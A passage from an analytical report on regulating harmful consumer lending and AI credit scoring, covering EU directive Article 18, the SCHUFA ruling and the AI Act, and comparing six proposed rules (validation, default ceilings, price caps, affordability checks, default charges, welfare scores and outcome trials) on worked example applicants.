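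Most governments were late in passing their laws. The European Commission's *JAN2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026) dates its proceedings against Estonia to January 2026. The Cyprus News Agency reported that 23 of the 27 member states had received formal notice for not reporting complete legislation, all except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

Several countries then caught up. Austria passed a Consumer Credit Act 2026, and German borrowers have had new rights since 20 November, including on small loans, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, a guide by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Louanchi's *Crédit à la consommation* (2026) gives the same starting date for France. Spain had not finished adapting its law by October, when the Commission gave it two more months, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).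 Two days after the rules were due to apply, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* still found differences between countries.

### Scores as decisions: the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Credit bureaus argued that they made no decisions, since they only supplied scores to lenders. A German woman challenged this argument in a dispute with SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA had told her the score and outlined how it worked, but called the details a trade secret.

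In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing such a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, a credit bureau could have avoided the rule because the lender formally made the decision, and the lender could have avoided it because the bureau calculated the score. The GDPR allows these decisions only with safeguards and on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract.

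Article 18 avoids much of this argument for consumer loans. If the assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, the consumer may ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. Arroyo Amayuelas notes that this covers lenders that buy a score and then decide for themselves, as well as platforms with no human involvement. When she wrote, it was still uncertain how much a lender must reveal, though the Court's legal adviser in the SCHUFA case thought a consumer should learn the method and the reasons for a result, but not the algorithm. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court required an intelligible explanation of how a company had actually used a person's data, and held that a formula alone would not be enough.

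These rights arose mainly from disputes about refusals, but Arroyo Amayuelas points out that the right to human intervention also applies when the lender grants the loan. B1 could therefore ask how the lender had assessed her and might learn that three in ten borrowers like her default. Credit Acceptance has to give some American borrowers a similar warning under its 2026 settlement. A European borrower has to ask for the information, and few people question an approval.

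### The AI Act and harm from approval

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to companies without the need for national legislation. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except to detect fraud. The recitals to the Consumer Credit Directive explain that such systems determine people's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, so the concern is with people whom a system shuts out.

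The table shows how the main duties apply to the bank in the American test case, which approves 1,000 people like B and correctly predicts that 300 will default.

| Duty | What the company must do | Does it reach the harm to B1? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The developer identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Only if the developer counts unaffordable debt among those risks |
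| Data quality | The developer uses relevant, representative data, with as few errors as possible | No, because the forecast is right |
| Human oversight | The developer makes supervision possible, and the lender assigns trained staff who can override the system | Only if staff know what a default would cost the borrower |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Before first use, the lender describes who may suffer which harms, and what it will do if they occur | Yes, if the lender considers approved borrowers as well as refused ones |

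The duties on data and accuracy would help when a model underestimates risk, as Upstart's did late in the pandemic, but not when a bank knows the risk and accepts it.

The impact assessment is the most promising of the four. Most private companies that use high-risk systems don't have to carry one out, but lenders that score individuals do, and they must send the results to a supervisor. An honest assessment in the test case would describe 300 people with damaged credit records, some of whom had lost their homes. The lender would have to plan for these harms, but the Act would not oblige it to refuse any loans. It is also uncertain how far ordinary financial loss counts as harm to fundamental rights, though the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions consumer protection.

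A lender might keep its profit model outside the high-risk category. The category depends on a system's intended purpose, and the lender could use one model to assess creditworthiness and another to rank creditworthy applicants by expected profit. It would argue that the ranking evaluates customers' value, not their creditworthiness. A regulator could reply that expected profit depends on the chance of repayment, so the ranking is a form of credit score. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

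Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments published in July 2026, reports that the duties for this group of high-risk systems will take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The delay was partly because technical standards were difficult to produce. Systems on the market by the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

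A credit model that a lender introduces in November 2027 could keep that exemption for years, because routine retraining may not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned for it. Switching the model from predicting default to predicting profit would be much harder to present as routine, because it would change the model's purpose. Until December 2027, Article 18 gives most European borrowers their main protection against a harmful approval, however the lender makes its decisions.

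### Langenbucher: why anti-discrimination law is not enough

Much of the debate about AI in lending concerns discrimination. Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, thinks anti-discrimination law fits AI credit models badly. It traditionally works by identifying the factor that caused an unequal result and testing whether the result would change without it. If a regulator removes a suspicious variable from a model with thousands of inputs, the model can reach the same decision using other variables that carry the same information.

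Her second argument bears directly on harm from approval. Anti-discrimination law protects groups that legislators have named, but a model can identify vulnerable people who belong to none of them. Langenbucher gives the example of lenders that target students, recent immigrants or refugees because they are likely to accept a higher price. Anti-discrimination law does not protect these borrowers unless the loans go disproportionately to people with a protected characteristic. A model could also pick out people who lack the time or skill to compare offers.

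Langenbucher thinks the important question is what the lender has told the model to look for, its "optimization goal". She gives an example from medicine, in which an American hospital system used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of treating patients as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones, so Black patients had to be much sicker to qualify. Researchers found the problem by asking what the algorithm predicted. Credit models trained on profit should be examined the same way, because profit is also a poor measure of how much a borrower benefits.

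Lenders treat these goals as trade secrets. Langenbucher argues that responsible-lending law puts regulators in a strong position to demand them, because it protects both the stability of the financial system and individual borrowers, whether or not they belong to a protected group, from over-indebtedness. She cites the requirement, already in the draft directive, to assess people in their own interest. She also warns that a goal may be as general as "meet a profit target", in which case a regulator might need its own AI to work out how the lender's model achieves it.

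Her proposal would help only if the law forbade some goals. Article 18 doesn't prohibit a lender from ranking everyone who passes the required check by expected profit, so a regulator who discovered this would still have to show that the check itself was inadequate. The directive is stricter about staff incentives than about the goals of software. Article 32 forbids lenders to pay the staff who assess creditworthiness according to how many applications they accept. The British lender whose staff bonuses rose with the number of loans would have to change its pay scheme in the EU, but it could replace the staff with a model trained on profit. Article 32 also requires lenders to act fairly and take account of consumers' interests when they design and grant credit, and a regulator could try to use that broader duty against such a model.

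### The people whom a duty to refuse shuts out

The main objection to Article 18 is that it will prevent loans that would have helped borrowers. The South African borrowers who kept their jobs had all failed their lender's normal checks, and any rule that excludes B also excludes B2. Applicants can't override a refusal by knowingly accepting the risk, as Credit Acceptance argued borrowers should be free to do.

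The vagueness of "likely" may make this worse. A lender that approves too many people risks losing its interest and must prove that its checks were adequate, while one that refuses too many faces no penalty under Article 18, since a positive assessment creates no right to a loan. A lender unsure whether a court would accept a 30% chance of default therefore has good reason to refuse applicants whose risk is well below that. A published threshold, even a fairly strict one, might exclude fewer people than this uncertainty does, but it would also make it easier for lenders to approve everyone just within it without further checks.

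The Commission foresaw the problem, and its 2021 proposal allowed some loans despite a negative assessment. Langenbucher mentions loans for exceptional healthcare costs, student loans and loans to people with disabilities. Governments had the exception removed because they wanted legal certainty and feared over-indebtedness. The recitals preserve a little of it by letting lenders consider evidence that a loan for studies or exceptional healthcare will increase the borrower's future income. These are examples, so a lender might treat a car repair that saves a job in the same way. The recitals make no such allowance for loans that help the borrower without raising income, such as one for a funeral or a broken boiler.

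The check also has to be proportionate, which should make small loans quicker to approve. That helps a shopper who wants to spread the cost of a coat, but it also means lighter checks in a market where some lenders depend on customers who pay late. The Dutch financial markets regulator reported in 2022 that late fees made up as much as 40% of revenue at some buy now, pay later firms. Shops have complained that even a light check is too much. In *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retail association Handelsverband welcomed protection against over-indebtedness but warned of high costs and less freedom in how people pay, just before the Christmas season.

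Some rejected applicants will find credit that the directive doesn't cover. Arroyo Amayuelas explains that a shop may let customers pay later without checking their creditworthiness if no third party provides the credit, the customer pays no interest or charges except limited late fees, and payment is due within 50 days of delivery, or 14 days for large online sellers. This is much safer than a payday loan, but it only helps people buying from that shop. Others will turn to relatives, or to lenders who ignore the law.

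Langenbucher suggests that governments could guarantee loans to people in hardship. Since the recitals let lenders count a guarantee, this might make some otherwise unlawful loans lawful. But if the state repaid the lender after a default and then pursued B1 for the money, she would still face the court costs and could still lose her home.

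## What six proposed rules would do to the same applicants

Europe's duty to refuse credit is one of several ways to stop lenders making harmful loans. To compare six of them, we'll apply each to the same applicants. The first example had one safe applicant, A, and two risky ones, B1 and B2, whose applications looked identical, although B1 would lose far more from a default. Each wants to borrow $1,000 for a year. The example didn't give A's gains and losses, so we'll assume they match B1's.

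| | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Lender's expected profit | $62.50 | $82 | $82 |
| Borrower's gain from a repaid loan | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Borrower's loss from a default | $1,000 | $1,000 | $300 |
| **Borrower's expected gain** | **+$140** | **−$160** | **+$50** |

An ideal rule would block B1's loan and allow the other two. If 100 people like B1 and 100 like B2 apply and the lender approves them all, the borrowers lose a combined $11,000. If it refuses them all, they neither gain nor lose. If it refuses only those like B1, the others gain a combined $5,000.

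### Better validation and explanation

The least disruptive proposal is to make banks check their models more thoroughly. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how large banks do this. FinRegLab drafted it with banks in a working group convened under an OCC programme. It is not binding, but supervisors could turn it into requirements.

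A reviewer who did not build the model first asks whether its design makes sense, including whether the data represent the people the bank will lend to and whether a simpler model would do nearly as well. The reviewer then rebuilds the model from the data to confirm that the results are the same. Next, in "outcomes testing", the reviewer runs the model on borrowers from a later period and measures how accurate and stable its predictions of repayment are. The test does not cover what else happens to borrowers.

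B passes this review because the model correctly forecast 30 defaults and $8,200 of profit for every hundred loans. The approvals stand, and the 200 borrowers still lose $11,000.

FinRegLab also explains how banks can give refused applicants accurate reasons. Shapley values, a common tool, divide the gap between an applicant's score and a comparison group's average among the facts that produced the gap. In FinRegLab's example, the four biggest contributions all concern late card payments, so listing them separately would repeat one reason four times. Grouping them leaves room in the notice for high credit use, large unsecured debts and a recent bankruptcy. To test a reason such as late payments, the bank can replace the applicant's payment history with a good applicant's and check whether the reason disappears and the predicted risk falls.

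Such a notice, which Better Markets wants lenders to send after every refusal, doesn't help B1, because she got her loan.

Better models help many other people. FinRegLab found in simulations that machine learning could raise approvals by as much as 4% at the risk limits mainstream lenders use. At 2023 volumes, that would mean about two million more card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. SME Finance Forum's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* reports that a model combining credit files with bank-account data was the most accurate of those FinRegLab tested, and approved relatively few people who went on to default. These gains come from correcting errors about risk, so they would not help B, whose risk the lender judged correctly.

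### When the regulator cannot follow the whole model

A regulator could instead use explanations to look for a conflict of interest. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator whose goals differ from the lender's and who cannot follow a model with hundreds of inputs. The regulator can either allow only simple models, which it fully understands, or allow complex ones and set limits on a short description of their behaviour, such as how the score changes with each of five variables. In the second case, the lender decides everything the description leaves out.

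Simple models give the regulator full control but lose accuracy. Blattner and colleagues prove that, for the regulator, limits on the description work better if

error in describing the disagreement < error in describing the regulator's ideal model

where each description uses only a few variables. A regulator who objects to one narrow feature of a model should therefore limit that feature and leave the rest alone. Simple models are better when the disagreement is very large or too complicated to summarise.

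It also matters which variables an explanation covers. In one example, a credit line secured on a home is a good sign in a normal economy and a bad one in a slump. A lender thinking mainly of normal times will reward it, which worries the regulator. A summary of how the model treats past defaults would not reveal this, even if past defaults accounted for most of the score. The regulator needs a "targeted" explanation, built from the variables it and the lender disagree about.

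Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. In one test, the regulator wanted minority and other applicants to have similar approval rates. A general explanation used the five variables that best predicted repayment, and a targeted one used the five that best predicted who belonged to a minority.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Average squared prediction error |
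|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, limits on a general explanation | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, limits on a targeted explanation | Almost none | 0.103 |

The targeted limits closed the gap and still left the lender with a more accurate model than the simple one. The researchers specified the regulator's preferences and assumed that the regulator knew what the lender's data showed, though a real regulator would often know less.

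With a profit model, the lender and regulator disagree about the borrower's gain or loss. A general explanation of the model might show only that income and past repayment matter most. A targeted one could show whether the score rises with signs that a borrower pays late, keeps topping up a loan or has wages that a court can garnish. That would help a regulator catch a lender seeking out borrowers like B. It would not distinguish B1 from B2, because their applications are the same and an explanation describes only how the model uses an application.

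### A ceiling of 10% on the chance of default

FinRegLab notes that fewer than 10% of borrowers worldwide fall behind on their loans, and that most banks aim for much lower rates. A legal ceiling of 10% on that share would therefore hardly affect a mainstream bank. The closest existing law is probably Article 18 of the European directive, which requires repayment to be "likely" but gives no figure.

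A's chance of default is 5%, so A gets the loan. B1 and B2 don't, and wouldn't under any ceiling below 30%. The 200 borrowers avoid their combined loss of $11,000, but the hundred people like B2 miss out on $5,000 they would have gained.

A ceiling does give lenders a reason to predict defaults well, since a better model can identify safe applicants whom a cruder one would reject. But a lender can also pass the test by underestimating risk. Blattner and colleagues mention banks that do this to borrow more against their loans, and a ceiling would give consumer lenders a similar motive. Supervisors would have to compare forecasts with later defaults, so this rule needs the validation described above.

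The ceiling also doesn't depend on what a default costs or what the loan is for. In the example, it is too strict even for B1, who gains on average until her default risk reaches 17%. The South African micro-lender's ordinary customers defaulted 15–20% of the time, so a 10% ceiling would probably have ended most of its business. But the trial found that access to its loans helped even marginal applicants keep their jobs.

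### A price cap of 24%

Under a 24% cap, the most the lender can earn in interest on B's loan is $240, down from $360. Its expected profit becomes

0.7 × $240 − 0.3 × $400 − $50 = −$2

and it refuses both B1 and B2. A pays $150, which is below the cap, and keeps the loan. Britain has capped payday loans since 2015, at a much higher yearly rate, and the United States caps most loans to service members at 36%.

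A cap narrows the range of risks at which the lender wants to make a harmful loan. Without it, the range runs from a 17% chance of default, above which B1 loses on average, to 41%, above which the lender does. With the cap, B1 pays $120 less if she repays, so she breaks even at 24% and the lender at just under 30%. A borrower in B1's circumstances with a 27% risk of default would still get a loan that hurts her on average.

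The refusal of B could also easily be reversed, since the lender is only $2 short. If it collected another $7 from each defaulter, the loan would be worth making again. A cap therefore gives the lender a reason to chase debts harder, which could increase B1's losses from a default. The lender might also sell insurance or other extras that the cap doesn't cover.

The cap can block loans that would have become good ones at the lower price. At 24%, the loan would be worth +$134 to B2 and −$76 to B1. If the lender made all 200 loans at that price, the borrowers would gain $5,800 in total and the lender would lose $400, so it has no reason to make them. But a cheaper loan may be easier to repay. If the lower price cut B's chance of default from 30% to 28%, the lender would make about $11 a loan and approve everyone. The cap's effect on people like B2 therefore depends heavily on how much the price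 affects defaults.

### An affordability assessment

Britain, Australia and the European Union all require some form of affordability check. If borrowers repay in twelve equal instalments, A owes about $96 a month and B about $113. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who has less than their monthly instalment left after rent, bills and other debts.

The benefit depends on whether people with little spare income are also the people a default would hurt most. The table shows some possibilities for the 200 borrowers, holding the chance of default at 30% for everyone.

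| | Refused, out of 100 like B1 | Refused, out of 100 like B2 | Borrowers' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 0 | 0 | −$11,000 |
| Spare income unrelated to the cost of default | 50 | 50 | −$5,500 |
| Spare income a good guide to it | 80 | 30 | +$300 |
| Refuse everyone | 100 | 100 | $0 |

If spare income is unrelated to the cost of default, checking it works no better than refusing half the applicants at random. Even a fairly good assessment barely beats refusing everyone, because a loan to someone like B1 does over three times as much harm as a loan to someone like B2 does good. The table understates the value of the check, though, because people with more spare income presumably default less often.

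B2's advantage is a family that would help, which doesn't show up in a monthly budget. A lender could ask about it, as Karlan and Zinman did when they surveyed people in the Philippines on whether they could raise 10,000 pesos from family or friends. A similar question might separate B1 from B2 quite well, but an applicant who wants the loan has a strong incentive to say yes.

There is good evidence of the problem these checks address, from the British payday study, and less of how well they work.

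### A charge on the lender for each default

A regulator could leave the decision to the lender and make defaults more expensive. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic and Normative Implications of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, Holli Sargeant, a legal researcher at Cambridge, argues that work on regulation should consider the incentives that shape behaviour in this market. A charge changes those incentives directly. If the lender pays a charge F whenever a borrower defaults,

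new expected profit = old expected profit − p × F

B stops being profitable when F reaches 82 ÷ 0.3, or about $273, and A when F reaches 62.50 ÷ 0.05, or $1,250. A charge of $300 would stop both B loans while costing the lender only $15 on A's.

Blattner and colleagues mention possible fines for banks with "excess defaults", and think the best policy would combine fines with checks on a model before the bank uses it. If "excess" means more defaults than the bank forecast, a bank that expects 300 defaults and gets 300 pays nothing. To protect B1, the charge has to apply to every default. One lender, Credit Acceptance, faces something a little like this under a settlement that makes it forgive most of the debt on certain loans that fail early.

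In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tax lenders and health insurers in simulated markets. Each firm paid a percentage of its profit, and the rate depended on how evenly it served different income groups, not on defaults. Participation became up to 16% more equal than with no regulation. Such a tax might do little about B, since a 40% rate would still leave the lender $49 of its $82 profit. The lender would change its decision only if approving B pushed it into a higher tax bracket. A fixed charge for each default, by contrast, weighs most on the loans most likely to fail.

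Setting the charge is difficult. To make the lender stop at the same risk as the borrower would, it has to satisfy

(interest − cost) ÷ (interest + loss on default + F) = borrower's break-even probability

On B's terms, the right charge is $1,100 for B1 and $15 for B2, but the lender can't tell them apart, so the same charge has to apply to both. Charging the lender for the harm a default causes doesn't work either. B2 loses $300 from a default, and a $300 charge makes the lender refuse a loan that would have benefited both the lender and B2, because the lender pays for B2's bad outcomes and receives nothing for the good ones.

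The lender could also raise its price. With a $300 charge, about $12 more interest would make B profitable again, so the charge probably needs to be paired with a price cap.

Blattner and colleagues object that a regulator who looks only at results can't tell a lender's bad choices from bad circumstances. Suppose the charge is $200. The lender still expects to make $22 on B. If a recession raises the default rate to 36%, it loses about $36 instead, even though its decision was reasonable at the time. A cautious lender would allow for this and refuse people the regulator never meant to exclude. The charge also comes only after the borrower has defaulted.

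### Putting the borrower's welfare into the score

None of these five rules requires measuring what a loan does to the borrower. Some computer scientists and economists have tried to make that measurement part of the lending decision. The idea grew out of the 2018 model by Liu, Dean and colleagues, who worried that a rule meant to treat groups fairly could lead a bank to approve people who then defaulted and ended up worse off.

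Several of the same researchers turned this into a method. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, give each person two scores, one for expected profit and one for expected benefit to that person. The lender approves the application if

(1 − α) × expected profit + α × expected benefit ≥ 0

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the lender considers only profit. With an equal weight of 0.5, the result is about +$101 for A, −$39 for B1 and +$66 for B2, which is the ideal outcome. But that requires a lender who knows which of the two risky applicants is B1. If it knows only that half of such people are like her, the average benefit is −$55, the result is +$13.50, and it approves both. It would have to raise α to about 0.6 before it refused them, and then it would refuse both.

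Rolf and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the ideal is at most the average error in each score, multiplied by its weight. A lender that puts a high weight on benefit therefore needs a good estimate of it. They also show diminishing returns, so the first dollars of profit that a lender gives up add the most benefit. They tried the method on an abalone fishery and on about 40,000 YouTube videos, where their results suggested it could substantially raise average quality with almost no loss of viewer engagement.

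*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* then applied it to the Nigerian phone loans. Giving up 1% of profit would have raised average well-being by about 61%, and the predicted benefits were largest for people with the lowest credit scores. The 61% is hard to interpret because the most profitable policy had an average effect slightly below zero, and a small change from a base near zero can produce a large percentage. The method predicted benefit from the credit score alone, so it would have given B1 and B2 the same prediction.

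Other information might separate them, such as the personality and attitude tests that Bryan and colleagues used in Egypt. Athey and colleagues, who had no such tests, could not tell whether the most profitable borrowers would gain. Welfare scores are therefore a promising method that needs better data. Their designers suggest that regulators could ask lenders to disclose the scores for audits, which seems more realistic for now than using them to decide who gets a loan.

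### Testing what happened to borrowers

A regulator could instead require lenders to find out how their loans affect people. Lenders could randomise some approvals, as the lenders in South Africa, the Philippines, Bosnia and Nigeria did, or compare applicants on either side of their cut-off, as the FCA did.

This is the only one of the six proposals that measures B1's lost tenancy. Other audits measure different outcomes. Coots and colleagues, for example, tested a lender for discrimination by comparing its profit on different groups, which would not detect B1's loss because the lender earns the same from B1 and B2.

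An average result still doesn't identify B1. If half the applicants are like her, the trial should show that the loan costs people like B an average of $55, and the lender could stop making it. If only one in five is like her, the average is a gain of $8, which doesn't show the harm to her. The lender has to record something at the start that distinguishes the two kinds of applicant, such as savings or help from family, and compare results for each group.

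Tracking only approved customers would be cheaper, but it would give the lender no comparison group. Among the British payday applicants, about 46% would have missed a payment on other credit in the second half of the year even without the loan. The lender would attribute all the missed payments to the loan or, more likely, none of them.

How many people would a trial need? For an outcome measured in dollars, an 80% chance of detecting an effect takes about

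people in each group = 15.7 × (spread of outcomes ÷ effect)²

Suppose that people's finances typically vary by $1,000 over the year for reasons unrelated to the loan, and that all approved applicants borrow and no refused applicants do.

| Effect to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| −$160, for people like B1 | About 1,200 |
| −$55, for an equal mix | About 10,400 |
| +$50, for people like B2 | About 12,600 |

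With take-up as low as in the Nigerian trial, each figure would be about seven times as large. Measuring the harm directly can make a much smaller trial sufficient. If every default by someone like B1 ended in eviction, and half of those approved were like her, approval would raise the eviction rate by 15 points, say from 5% to 20%. A trial of about 150 people would probably detect that. Real loans are unlikely to have such large effects, and detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 16,000 people.

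With the equal mix, refusing half of the 10,400 applicants at random costs the lender about $426,000 in profit if it would normally have approved them all. Interviews at an assumed $30 each add roughly $310,000. Only a large lender could afford this every few years, though a regulator could pool several lenders' applicants or use credit files instead of interviews.

The ethics of a trial depend on what would have happened without it. If the lender already approves people like B, a trial withholds the loan from half of them, which on these figures spares them harm on average but costs each refused B2 $50. If the lender normally refuses them, the trial exposes them to a new risk. The lender could ask for consent, exclude anyone who clearly can't afford the loan and stop early if serious harm appears. It could also forgive defaulters' debts, but that would remove part of the harm the trial is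 meant to measure.

Results also arrive at least a year after the loans are made, and by then the lender may have changed its model or its prices. A trial therefore suits a loan that a lender intends to keep selling on similar terms, and it can't replace a check on each applicant.

### The six proposals compared

| Proposal | A | B1 | B2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better validation and explanation | Loan | Loan, with an expected loss of $160 | Loan, with an expected gain of $50 | The forecast for B is already accurate |
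| 10% ceiling on the chance of default | Loan | No loan | No loan | Takes no account of what a default costs |
| 24% price cap | Loan | No loan | No loan | Collecting $7 more from each defaulter makes B profitable again |
| Affordability assessment | Loan, with $96 a month to spare | No loan, if she has less than $113 a month to spare | Loan, with $113 a month to spare | Spare income may be a poor guide to the cost of default |
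| Charge of more than $273 for each default | Loan, up to a charge of $1,250 | No loan | No loan | The lender can raise its price, and pays for bad luck as well as bad decisions |
| Test of borrower outcomes | Loan | No loan, if the lender records what sets her apart | Loan, on the same condition | Slow, and may need thousands of people |
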